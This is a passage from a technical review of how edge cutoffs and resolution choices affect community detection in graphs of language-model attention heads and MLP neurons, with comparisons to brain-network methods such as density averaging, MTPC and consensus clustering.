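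Huang and colleagues then used Louvain to divide the cut graph into modules and gave each head two scores. The core score is the share of a head's edge weight that stays inside its own module. The bridge score is a weighted version of the participation coefficient used in brain research:

Bridge_i = 1 − Σ (s_ik / s_i)²

Here s_ik is the weight of head i's edges to module k and s_i is the total weight of its edges. If all the edges go to one module, the score is 0, and if they are spread equally over four modules, it is 0.75. The two scores overlap, since a head with a core score of 1 must have a bridge score of 0.

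They also estimated each head's importance from how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the size of the head's output. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89.3% of the most important quarter of heads had bridge scores at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. Core scores were above the median for 49.4% of the important heads and 23.8% of the rest, which means only 30% of all heads were above it. Half would be if no scores were tied, so at least a fifth of the heads must have exactly the median core score. The study doesn't explain why.

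The cutoff can affect these scores by leaving some heads with no edges. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used a density of 25%, from the middle of the range common in brain research. This left between 2.8% and 9.4% of the heads in four models without edges, so they looked for modules in a separate graph that links each head to its nearest neighbours. Under the formulas of Huang and colleagues, a head with no edges gets a bridge score of 1 and a core score of 0, the most extreme version of the profile they associate with unimportant heads.

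This probably explains only a small part of their result. Even if 9.4% of the heads in Llama 3.2 3B were isolated and all of them were unimportant, leaving them out would raise the 36.9% to only about 42%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the graph could guide weight pruning. They removed 50% or 70% of each model's weights, but removed fewer from heads with high core scores and low bridge scores, and from layers with many such heads. The pruned models predicted text better than models pruned with competing rules, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) up to 20% lower.

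The claim about individual heads has much weaker support. The table below gives the perplexity of Qwen3 8B after two pruning methods removed 70% of its weights. "Even" means the method removed the same share everywhere.

| Pruning method | Even | Head scores only | Layer scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 30.1 | 40.1 | 30.3 | 20.1 |
| Wanda | 71.1 | 97.6 | 58.3 | 52.6 |

Protecting heads according to their scores, without also varying how much was removed from each layer, made the model worse than pruning evenly. If high core and low bridge scores reliably marked the heads that matter, this protection should have helped. The head scores improved the results only when combined with the layer scores, which Huang and colleagues describe as the main signal.

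### A graph built from pruned models

In the work of Huang and colleagues, the cutoff acts on a finished table of similarities. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used weight pruning to produce the edge weights themselves. They studied three models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Their nodes are the weight matrices in each layer, four for attention and three for the feedforward part. (They call each matrix a "module" and a group of matrices a "community".)

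They began with 174 multiple-choice datasets, on subjects from mathematics to common sense. For up to 100 questions in each, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 which of 53 cognitive skills, such as working memory or empathy, the question required. They then counted how often each dataset required each skill.

They then pruned a separate copy of the model for every dataset, using a program called LLM-Pruner. It estimates how much the loss on that dataset would change without each weight, and removes weights whose estimate falls below a threshold τ. The researcher chooses the pruning ratio, the share of weights to remove, and this determines τ. The link between dataset j and matrix k is

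B_jk = (1 − |change in accuracy|) × (share of the matrix's weights kept)

Multiplying these values by the skill counts and adding up the products over all datasets links every matrix to every skill. Two matrices then get a heavy edge if they link strongly to the same skills, as do two skills that link strongly to the same matrices.

The pruning ratio therefore affects every edge before the graph is built. If the ratio were zero, every matrix would keep all its weights for every dataset and accuracy would not change. All matrices would then have identical links to the skills, every edge between matrices would have the same weight, and there would be no groups. Any groups come from differences in which weights the program removes, and those differences depend on the ratio. Dropping edges from the finished graph could not reproduce this effect, because changing the ratio also changes the weights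 of the remaining edges.

A high pruning ratio can give the most influence to datasets whose questions the model could never answer, because the accuracy factor is smaller when pruning lowers accuracy more. If accuracy on a dataset falls from 80% to 25%, the factor is 0.45. If the model was only guessing at 25% before pruning and still is afterward, the factor is 1.

Because the combined network was very dense, Bhandari and colleagues also thinned it with a random procedure designed to preserve its large-scale structure. They note that this procedure gives a different result each time. They ran Louvain 100 times and grouped the nodes that most often ended up together, which makes the modules depend less on Louvain's randomness. But all 100 runs used the same thinned network, so we can't tell from them whether repeating the thinning would have produced different groups.

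### Skills, categories and fine-tuning

Bhandari and colleagues compared the groups of skills in their network with four categories from cognitive science: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. They repeated the comparison for all three models, at several pruning ratios and with two pruning strategies. One strategy removes blocks such as whole attention heads, and the other removes channels running through many layers. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, so the groups never matched the categories much better than chance.

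The pruning ratio doesn't explain this lack of a match, but the sweep doesn't show that the groups themselves were stable. Two completely different partitions can both have an index of zero with the same four categories, so testing stability would require comparing the groups at one ratio directly with those at another. One would also expect no match if the groups were mostly noise or if ChatGPT had labelled the questions poorly, so the lack of a match is weak evidence about how the models organise skills.

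The groups of weight matrices differed in their skills at every ratio (p < 0.05). This result is less informative than it seems, because the graph's edges already join matrices with similar skill profiles. A search for groups should therefore find groups with different profiles.

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen data, gave a more independent test. Bhandari and colleagues matched each group of matrices with datasets that needed similar skills, then trained only that group on them. For comparison, they also trained either a random set of the same size or all the matrices. Training the matched group changed its weights the most, but the resulting accuracy did not differ significantly from the accuracy after training the random set. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

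The random sets were quite similar to the groups they replaced. If a group contained a query matrix from one layer, the random set contained a query matrix from one or two layers away. The result is therefore evidence against the exact membership of the groups, but a group could still mark roughly the right part of the model. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models resemble the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialised regions depend heavily on each other, but groups with arbitrary boundaries would have given the same result.

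### Noise without a scanner

Two of the main reasons for dropping weak links in brain research were noisy scans and the computation that large graphs require. Neither justifies removing 75% of the edges between a language model's heads. A model given the same text twice has the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so a weak edge is not due to a noisy scan. The graph is also small enough to analyze in full, since even the 1,600 heads of Qwen3 14B have only about 1.3 million pairs.

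An edge uses a limited sample to estimate how similarly two heads behave across all text. The similarity measure of Huang and colleagues can overestimate this, because canonical correlation analysis searches for the mixtures of each head's directions that match best, and some will match by chance. If two unrelated heads each had 100 directions, their squared correlations over 400 questions would average about 0.25. Their edge weight would be about 50, well above the 29 for two heads with 20 correlations of 0.9. A density cutoff could then keep the accidental edge and drop the real one. Equal densities can distort comparisons between patients and healthy people in the same way. Using more questions would reduce the problem, and shuffling the order of the questions for one head in each pair would show how large it is.

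All the heads in a layer read the same vector at the same time, so they can be strongly correlated without passing information to each other. Better measurement can't solve this problem. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, regard this shared input as the main artifact in graphs of head activity. They measured the size of each head's output at every token and correlated the heads after removing the effect of the shared vector's size, much as some brain researchers remove the whole brain's average signal. They kept all positive correlations, without a density cutoff.

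The same problem could raise the small-world index. The shared vector changes gradually from layer to layer, so heads in nearby layers also have similar inputs. If the similarity of two heads depended only on how many layers separate them, then at a density of 25% each head would be linked to those in the nearest few layers, in a chain much like the earlier ring of 100 signals. This graph would have no separate groups of heads, but its index would be above 2, higher than that of any model in the table.

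The architecture can also create groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, sets of four heads share key and value weights. Li and colleagues found that correlations between heads in the same layer averaged 0.36 in absolute value within these sets and 0.18 between them. Modules that follow such sets partly reflect the designers' decision rather than something the model learned.

Unlike brain researchers, people who study language models can run a control by repeating the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. The copy has the same architecture and receives the same input but has learned nothing. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, using 26 heads whose roles in the task with John and Mary were already known. The match between modules and roles, measured by normalised mutual information, was 0.37 to 0.41 in the trained model and 0.05 in the random one. Shuffling the role labels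 gave an average of 0.17, so training accounts for at least some of the match.

Li and colleagues still had to choose a resolution parameter, γ. They tried 16 values from 0.5 to 2 and kept the partition with the highest Q. But raising γ lowers the Q of every partition, so the highest possible Q falls too. Unless Louvain misses the best partition, this rule always selects 0.5, the value in the range that favours the largest modules.

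## Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

When Bhandari and colleagues trained one of their modules, it did no better than a random set of similar matrices, which left doubt about exactly which matrices belonged in it. Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested membership more strictly. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons, which they call communities, and ablated each group on text they had not used in the search. They also chose edges differently, based on how surprising it is that two neurons matter for the same predictions.

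The nodes are neurons in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as SAE features, although many researchers had given up on neurons as units of analysis.

### From ten million prompts to a graph

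Shilov and colleagues used 10 million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million chosen to cover things like code and quiz questions. For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the last token:

a = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much that prediction depends on the neuron. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, so every prompt contributed 150 of the 430,080 neurons in those layers.

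Keeping the top five neurons is also a cutoff and, like a density cutoff, it keeps the same number whether one neuron matters or fifty do. Earlier researchers had traced addition in this model to 28 neurons in layer 18, but one prompt can contribute at most five of them, so the edges among all 28 have to build up over many prompts. Shilov and colleagues describe an addition community of eight neurons in two layers. The limit of five may be one reason it is so small, though the search could also have split a larger group.

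They then counted the prompts on which each pair of neurons appeared together. Popular neurons often appear together by chance, so they weighted the edge between each pair by a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what the two neurons' popularity would predict. They dropped every edge with a count below 5 or a z-score below 8.

### The Constant Potts Model

To find communities, the team ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced as an alternative to modularity. In its simplest form, the score is

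Σ (w_c − γ × n_c(n_c − 1) / 2)

The sum runs over the communities, w_c is the total edge weight inside community c, and n_c is its number of nodes. Merging two communities raises the score only if the average edge weight between their nodes, counting missing edges as zero, is greater than γ.

Whether two communities merge therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the graph, so this score avoids the resolution limit of modularity. For example, two groups of ten nodes joined by a single edge have one edge among 100 possible pairs, so they merge if γ is below 0.01 and stay separate otherwise. A cutoff that deletes edges elsewhere in the graph doesn't change this.

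Shilov and colleagues used six values of γ: 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. For two equally popular neurons, the z-score is roughly the share of each neuron's prompts on which the other also appears, multiplied by the square root of the total number of prompts. With 10 million prompts, a z-score equal to the lowest γ, 32, means an overlap of about 1%, and one equal to the highest, 1,024, means about 32%. The edge cutoff of 8 requires an overlap of about 0.3%.

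After the search, they removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons. They pooled the communities from all six values, which keeps any group found at any resolution, whereas a consensus method would look for groups that recur across the partitions.

### Necessity and sufficiency

The team tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. In each test, they set some neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction. Because a community can span many layers, they zeroed its neurons in different subsets of those layers.

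| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |

The layer necessity test rules out prompts that don't need the MLP neurons in the chosen layers, because any group of neurons there would seem sufficient for those prompts. A prompt counts as explained if some community passes all three tests on the same layers. The explanation is partial because the other layers and all the attention heads keep working.

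The table shows how many held-out prompts the communities explain for different sets of resolutions.

| Values of γ | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| 256 (best single value) | 5.7% |
| 128 and 512 (best pair) | 8.1% |
| 128, 256 and 512 | 9.0% |
| The six values from 32 to 1,024 | 10.3% |
| Fourteen values from 0.25 to 2,048 | 10.4% |

The best single resolution misses nearly half the prompts that all six resolutions explain together, so where the boundaries fall affects which groups pass. For most of these prompts, one community explains several layers. Coverage is 8.7% if one community has to explain at least four layers, and 3.3% if at least twelve.

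With so many candidates, some groups will pass by luck or because they contain one powerful neuron. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer. The swaps preserved each community's size and layers, and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. In a separate comparison based on one million discovery prompts, the real communities explained 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. The real groupings therefore matter, but random groupings could account for nearly a third of the coverage.

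### The neurons behind "an"

One community makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after the article "an". It has six neurons in six layers, between layer 2 and layer 14. For the text "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", at 75%. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial", at 33%.

The team tested these neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the community had passed the tests on them. Ablating the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the team kept the six and four "always on" neurons and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. The community is also specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 held-out prompts on which it passed the tests ended in "an".

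Further tests on 100 prompts showed that the members partly substitute for each other. All other MLP neurons in the six layers were still ablated, except the "always on" ones. Removing any single member left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, and keeping just two, one in layer 14 and one in layer 5, held it at 0.07. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

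The tests therefore only loosely determine the boundary of the "an" community. Leaving out any one of its six neurons would barely affect sufficiency. The tests also wouldn't detect an extra neuron that is inactive on these prompts, since ablating or keeping it changes nothing. Adding a neuron that supports the same prediction generally makes both the necessity and sufficiency tests easier to pass, so the tests do nothing to keep communities small. Community size depends instead on how the search divides the graph, mainly through γ, and on the limit of 128 neurons, which the team calls arbitrary.

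### Which settings the team varied

Shilov and colleagues varied the size limit and still explained 6.7% of prompts with communities of at most 16 neurons. They also tried fourteen resolutions, and a separate search on the discovery prompts selected the same six. They compared eight ways of scoring neurons. Scores that used only activations, without gradients, explained 2.5 to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities.

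All the reported communities come from graphs built with three fixed cutoffs: a minimum count of 5, a minimum z-score of 8 and five neurons per layer.

The comparison based on one million prompts comes closest to testing the edge cutoffs. For a given strength of association, a z-score grows with the square root of the number of prompts. If that run also used cutoffs of 5 and 8, a pair needed an association about three times as strong as in the main experiment to reach a z-score of 8, and had to appear together ten times as often to reach a count of 5. Coverage was still 9.9%, against 10.3% in the main experiment. This suggests that coverage is not very sensitive to the edge cutoffs, although the two runs used different test prompts, and similar coverage doesn't mean the communities were the same. The team also reports that the search is sensitive to the data used to build the graph.

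### Cutoffs based on surprise

A cutoff on the raw count would favour popular neurons. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts should appear together 100,000 times by chance, while two specialised neurons might appear on only 50 prompts, always together. A cutoff based on surprise compares each edge with a null model that accounts for popularity.

In *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010) used a similar method to link films that share more actors than the sizes of their casts would predict. For each pair, they calculated the exact probability of sharing at least that many actors by chance. Testing millions of pairs produces many false positives, so they corrected for the number of tests. The strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by that number, kept 1% of the links and 16% of the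 films. A looser correction, which limits the expected share of false links, kept 7% of the links and 47% of the films. Accounting for cast size did not remove the need to decide how strict to be, and that decision strongly affected how many films stayed in the network.

The disparity filter, from Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, uses a different null model. It takes one node at a time and asks whether any of its edges carries an unusually large part of its strength. If a node has k edges and an edge carries a share p of its total weight, the probability of a share at least that large, if the weight were divided at random, is

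α = (1 − p)^(k − 1)

The filter keeps an edge if this value is below the significance level for at least one of its two nodes. At the 0.05 level, an edge with 30% of a node's total weight passes if the node has ten edges (0.7⁹ = 0.04), but if the node has only two edges, the edge needs more than 95%. Because the filter uses shares, it can keep the main connections of weak nodes, which an absolute cutoff would remove. In a network of 1,078 US airports, a significance level of 0.05 kept 17% of the routes but 66% of the airports and 83% of the traffic.

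In the eight-node graph from the first section, α is 0.09 for edges within pairs, 0.29 for edges between pairs in the same half and 0.63 for edges between halves. The half-strength copy has the same values, so the filter treats the two graphs alike, unlike an absolute cutoff. But the modules still depend on the significance level, much as they depended on the earlier cutoffs. A level of 0.1 keeps only the edges within pairs, 0.3 keeps all edges within each half and 0.7 keeps every edge. The customary level of 0.05 keeps none.

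*An Evaluation Tool for Backbone Extraction Techniques in Weighted Complex Networks* describes several other filters of this kind, which differ in their null models. Kirkley (2024) objects in *Fast nonparametric inference of network backbones for weighted graph sparsification* that these filters leave the most critical choice, the number of edges to keep, to the user.

### A rough test of the z-score cutoff

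Counts of rare events don't follow a normal curve, so a z-score of 8 may be a less strict threshold than it sounds. If they did, the chance of a value that high would be about 6 in 10 quadrillion, and accidental edges should be practically absent even among the 92 billion possible pairs of neurons. Dunning warned in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* that studies of text often assume normality without justification, which limits their ability to analyse the rare events that make up much of real text.

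A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose all 430,080 neurons were equally popular and appeared independently of each other. Each prompt selects five of the 14,336 neurons in a layer, so the expected number of prompts shared by two neurons is

10,000,000 × (5 / 14,336)² ≈ 1.2

Shilov and colleagues do not give their formula for the z-score. If they use the usual one (the count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation), a pair needs 11 shared prompts to reach 8. Under a Poisson distribution, which suits counts of rare events, the chance of that is about 7 in 100 million. Among 92 billion pairs, there would be about 6,600 accidental edges.

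In reality, popularity is very uneven. The average neuron appears on 0.035% of prompts, while the "always on" neurons appear on more than 20%. Popular neurons raise the average expected count, so most pairs probably have an expected count below 1.2. The table repeats the calculation for other expected counts, each time assuming that all 92 billion pairs have the same one. Its last column shows how many prompts a pair would need to share to be significant at the 1% level under a Poisson test with a Bonferroni correction.

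| Expected shared prompts | Needed to pass both cutoffs | Accidental edges | Needed with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 7,100 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 6,600 | 17 |
| 10 | 36 | 15 | 42 |

The graph could therefore contain from thousands to more than a million accidental edges, but they are probably too weak to create communities. Two neurons joined only by an edge with a weight below γ do not merge, and the lowest γ in the main experiment was 32. By the same Poisson calculation, even the least favourable expected count would give only about six accidental edges that strong. Deleting edges with z-scores between 0 and 8 also lowers the average weight between two groups by less than 8, which would rarely affect a merger at a γ of 256. The exact z-score cutoff may therefore matter less than γ.

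The count cutoff is different because it can remove very heavy edges, and it affects rare behaviours most. If two neurons each appear on 100 prompts and share four of them, the expected count is 0.001 and the z-score is about 126. That would be enough to merge them at a γ of 32 or 64, but the cutoff removes the edge because four is below the minimum of five.

The null model also does not account for different kinds of prompts. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of all prompts, always within the quarter that come from mathematical texts, but are otherwise unrelated. Under the null model they should share 1,000 prompts by chance, but they would share about 4,000, for a z-score of 95. Such an edge shows that the neurons share a subject, but not necessarily a computation. Recalculating the z-scores within each type of text would show how many edges depend on this effect.

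### Groups that the cutoffs destroy

The causal tests can reject a community that an accidental edge created if its neurons don't affect the prediction, because ablating them then changes little. But the tests only evaluate groups that have already been formed, so they can't add back a neuron that a cutoff separated from its community or rejoin the halves of a split community.

The "an" community could have been lost this way if a cutoff had separated its neurons in layers 5 and 14 from the other four. In the tests on 100 prompts, removing those two neurons raised the average divergence to 0.65, just below the 0.7 required for necessity, and removing the other four raised it to only 0.07. Each part would fail on average because the other compensates for its loss, and the tests would discard both even though the full community passes.

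Bongiorno, London and colleagues (2017), in *Core of communities in bipartite networks*, measured such losses in artificial networks with 50 known communities. They moved a growing share of the links at random, then searched for communities with and without a cutoff like that of Tumminello and colleagues. Without the cutoff, the algorithm merged separate communities once more than about 40% of the links were misplaced. With it, nodes placed in the same community almost always belonged together, until the cutoff left the network empty. But well before then, many nodes had lost all their links and no longer belonged to any community. When 50 to 70% of the links were misplaced, the looser of their two corrections still recovered the communities better than using every link. A cutoff based on surprise can thus find the core of a community reliably while missing many of the community's other members.

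The 10.3% coverage is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of Llama's behaviour that small groups of neurons can explain. Some of the remaining prompts may depend on communities that the cutoffs broke up, but others probably involve too many neurons for any small group to explain them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In the team's classification of its communities, retrieval and computation together account for only 2.9% of the explained prompts, compared with 31.3% for common phrases.

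## Using many cutoffs instead of one

Shilov and colleagues pooled communities from six resolutions but built the graph with a single set of edge cutoffs. A researcher can also repeat the analysis at several cutoffs. The result then doesn't depend on one value, but the researcher has to decide which cutoffs to include and how to combine their results.

### Sweeping and averaging over densities

The simplest approach is to report a measure at several densities, as *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* does in its supplementary tables. But if a difference appears at only some densities, readers have no rule for deciding whether to believe it. Lohse and colleagues add that testing at several thresholds increases the risk of false positives.

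Averaging over densities gives a single number. Ginestet, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Brain Network Analysis*, studied a version that uses every possible density. It starts with a graph of only the strongest edge, adds the next strongest, and continues until every edge is present. The researcher binarises each graph, calculates a measure T, such as global efficiency, and takes the average:

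T_avg = Σ p(k) × T(G_k)

Here G_k is the graph of the k strongest edges, and p(k) is the weight given to that density, which is often the same for all densities. A network of 90 brain regions has 4,005 such graphs, but a random sample of about a quarter of them gave a good approximation.

Ginestet and colleagues proved that this average depends only on the rank order of the edges. Halving or squaring every positive weight preserves the order, so every G_k stays the same. Their data came from 43 volunteers who did a memory task at four levels of difficulty. The average connection strength between brain regions changed with difficulty (p = 0.01), but integrated efficiency did not clearly change under any range or weighting they tried (p = 0.25 to 0.86).

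They also showed that keeping the edge weights is not always a good alternative. If the weakest edge is at least half as heavy as the strongest, the direct edge between two nodes is always the shortest route, so weighted global efficiency is the average edge weight.

The proof does not cover noise, which changes the order of the edges, so averaging over densities doesn't solve the problem that van den Heuvel and colleagues found. Edges of equal weight are also a problem, because they enter in an arbitrary order and create random structure. The networks must have equal numbers of edges, so *Picture free recall performance linked to the brain's structural connectome*, which uses sparse networks, integrates only up to the highest density that every person's network reaches.

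The main objection is that researchers still have to choose the range of densities. Ginestet and colleagues constructed two networks with the same efficiency over one range of densities but different efficiencies over the full range. They therefore recommend integrating over all densities and reporting the results for several weightings. But if all densities are weighted equally, graphs with densities above 30% get 70% of the weight. These graphs are denser than those in most of the brain studies described earlier, and they contain the most chance correlations.

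An average can also hide the fact that the ranking of two models reverses as the cutoff changes. In the earlier example, one model's heads form three groups and the other's form ten. The small-world index was higher for ten groups at a density of 15% and for three groups at 35%. Averaged over 15, 25 and 35%, the indices are 1.75 for three groups and 1.89 for ten, so the models look similar. Averaging over only 15 and 25% gives 1.33 for three groups and 2.29 for ten, while averaging over only 25 and 35% gives 2.00 for three and 1.21 for ten.

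Averaging is even less useful for finding modules. The best Q of the eight-node graph is 0 at a cutoff of 0.1, 0.5 at 0.3 and 0.75 at 0.7. The average, 0.42, does not correspond to any partition.

### Differences that persist over neighbouring cutoffs

Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015), in *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*, avoid averaging by comparing groups at each cutoff separately. Their method, multi-threshold permutation correction (MTPC), works as follows:

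1. Cut every person's network at each cutoff in a wide range and calculate the measure of interest.
2. At each cutoff, calculate a test statistic for the difference between the two groups.
3. Shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the statistics for each shuffle.
4. Take the largest statistic from each shuffle, whatever its cutoff. The critical value is the one that only 5% of these maxima exceed.
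5. Find every stretch of neighbouring cutoffs where the real statistic exceeds the critical value, and calculate the area under the curve there.
6. Accept the difference if this area is larger than the average area of such stretches in the shuffled data.

Graphs at neighbouring cutoffs share most of their edges, so they are not independent evidence. Graphs built from the shuffled data overlap in the same way, so MTPC accounts for this, unlike the common method that Langer and colleagues criticised.

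Drakesmith and colleagues tested MTPC on brain scans of 248 healthy people. Each edge weight was the number of nerve-fibre paths that a computer had traced between two regions. The team took the data from a random half of the people and removed some of the paths between the brain's hemispheres, then tried to detect the loss using cutoffs of 0 to 30 paths. They also tried another method, which summed each person's measure over all cutoffs before comparing the groups. The table shows where the difference was visible, and roughly the smallest average loss that each method detected.

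| Measure | Cutoffs where visible | MTPC | Sum over cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global efficiency | 1 and above | 8% | Not detected |
| Betweenness (how many shortest routes pass through a node) | 5 and above | 8% | 8% |
| Clustering | 1 to 7 | 8% | 12% |
| Small-world index | 7 to 15 | 8% | 16% |

The sum did not reveal the difference in efficiency, even though the groups differed at nearly every cutoff. Efficiency falls steeply as the cutoff rises, so the values at the lowest cutoffs dominate the sum, and the groups hardly differed there. For clustering and the small-world index, including cutoffs where the groups did not differ diluted the difference found at other cutoffs.

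MTPC can also reject a difference that looks significant. Drakesmith and colleagues compared 37 people who had a brain injury with 27 healthy people. Clustering differed between the groups at every cutoff from 20 paths up, but the area of this stretch was 364, below the 760 required. The differences in efficiency and the small-world index passed the test.

The researcher still has to choose a range. Drakesmith and colleagues recommend a wide one, because testing each cutoff separately prevents dilution. But adding cutoffs can raise, and never lower, the largest statistic in each shuffle, so a wider range can make the critical value harder to reach. The method also assumes that changing the cutoff affects both groups in the same way. If the groups differ in density, Drakesmith and colleagues suggest matching their densities at each cutoff, unless the researcher is studying the loss of connections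 itself.

A structural difference between groups can persist across many cutoffs because the groups differ in overall connectivity, so persistence alone doesn't show what caused the difference. *Examining cognition and brain networks using magnetoencephalography in paediatric autoimmune encephalitis* uses MTPC with 5,000 shuffles, then checks whether the groups with significant differences also differed in overall connectivity.

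The same procedure could compare two types of language model, but it would need many models of each. There are only 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a one-sided test could never give a p-value below 0.05.

### Separating strong edges from weak ones

A density sweep keeps the strongest edges in every graph, so they influence every result. Lohse and colleagues examined the roles of strong and weak edges in two other ways.

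Soft thresholding raises every weight to a power r. At r = 0 all edges count equally, and as r increases the strong edges dominate. In the eight-node graph, the best partition is one module when r is below about 0.26, the two halves from there to just under 3, and the four pairs above that, which is the same order as when the cutoff is raised. Because soft thresholding removes no edges, the researcher can return from the pairs to the halves by lowering r. But r = 1 is only one setting among many, and Lohse and colleagues found that Q peaked at a different r in each tested network whose edges all had different weights.

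They also measured how much Q depends on strong edges by randomly rewiring some edges. In structural brain networks, rewiring a large share of the weakest edges barely changed the weighted Q, but rewiring even a few of the strongest reduced it drastically. The weighted Q may therefore stay constant when a cutoff removes weak edges, whether or not those edges contained structure.

Windowed thresholding examines weak edges directly by keeping only the edges in one band of weights, such as the weakest quarter, and binarising them. Every window has the same number of edges, so differences in density don't affect the comparison. In the structural brain networks, windows of strong edges were the most modular, but even the weakest edges had a higher Q than a random graph. This agrees with what Sarkar and colleagues found by removing the strongest edges first. However, Lohse and colleagues point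 out that noise concentrated in particular brain regions could also give weak edges a non-random pattern.

They then compared 29 people with schizophrenia and 29 healthy people, using windows of 5%. The groups differed in modularity mainly in the windows with the strongest and the weakest edges. In the windows between, both groups had modularity close to that of random graphs. An ordinary cutoff would have discarded the weakest edges, and an average over all windows would have diluted the difference.

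A window can't show how strong and weak edges together form modules. In the eight-node graph, the window with the sixteen weakest edges contains only connections between the halves. Its best Q is 0, so on its own it gives no sign of modules, even though the weakness of those edges separates the halves in the full graph. Researchers also have to choose the window's width, though Lohse and colleagues report similar results for other widths in their structural and artificial networks.

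### Consensus clustering

The methods so far combine measures, but a search for modules produces partitions, which Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012) combine in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*. They run a community detection algorithm many times on the same graph and record, for every pair of nodes, the share of partitions that put both in one module. These shares form the consensus matrix, which is itself a weighted graph. They set every share below a threshold τ to zero and run the algorithm many times on the resulting graph. If the new partitions still differ, they build another consensus matrix from them and repeat.

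The procedure was designed for algorithms like Louvain, whose results vary from run to run. Lancichinetti and Fortunato tested it on artificial networks of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes with known modules, combining 150 partitions of each. For all four algorithms for which they report full results, including Louvain, the consensus was closer to the true modules than the average run was.

The same procedure can combine partitions from different cutoffs. In the eight-node graph, a cutoff of 0.1 gives one module, 0.3 gives two halves, and 0.7 gives four pairs. Nodes in the same pair are therefore together in all three partitions, nodes in the same half but different pairs in two, and nodes in different halves in one. The consensus matrix has the same pattern as the original graph, with weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

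The shares depend on which cutoffs the researcher includes. The table shows four grids and the best partition of the consensus matrix at γ = 1. Members of a pair always have a share of 1.

| Cutoffs | Same half, different pairs | Different halves | Result with τ = 0 | Result with τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Two halves | Two halves |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 2/5 | 1/5 | Two halves | Four pairs |
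| 0.1, 0.3 and seven from 0.55 to 0.85 | 2/9 | 1/9 | Four pairs | Four pairs |
| Five from 0.05 to 0.15, 0.3, 0.7 | 6/7 | 5/7 | One module | One module |

Adding high cutoffs lowers the share of cutoffs at which nodes in the same half stay together, even though the added cutoffs all produce the same graph and add no information. Enough high cutoffs change the consensus from halves to pairs, and enough low ones merge all the nodes into one module. A large share therefore means that two nodes stayed together at most of the chosen cutoffs, but it is not the probability that they belong together.

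The threshold τ is another cutoff, applied to the consensus matrix. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that its best value depended on the algorithm. A low τ worked best for Louvain, and a fairly high one for another method that maximises Q. They could find these values only because they knew the true modules.

### Replacing the threshold and spacing the grid

*Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks* (Jeub, Sporns and Fortunato, 2017) replaces τ with a statistical test. The method calculates how often two nodes would share a module by chance, given the partitions being combined, and splits a group only if the observed frequencies differ significantly from that. It then repeats the test inside each new group. This produces a hierarchy, such as halves that contain pairs, so the researcher does not have to choose one level. The method suits partitions from different resolutions or cutoffs,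 which can differ because the network has structure at several scales and not only because of noise.

Jeub and colleagues' method found no communities in artificial networks where at least 80% of the edges ran between the planted modules. The procedure with τ still returned modules in these networks, but they were essentially unrelated to the planted ones. Jeub and colleagues also compared τ values of 0 and 0.9 using a Louvain-like algorithm, and this time 0.9 worked better. This supports their view that the best τ depends on the situation and that researchers usually can't infer it from the data.

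Researchers must still choose a significance level, but this is a more familiar choice, and the results for several real networks were very similar at 0.05 and 0.01. The method needs many partitions, typically 250 to 1,000 in the tests, because with only a few, chance alone might explain why two nodes are never in the same module. The method also tends to add intermediate levels that merge true modules.

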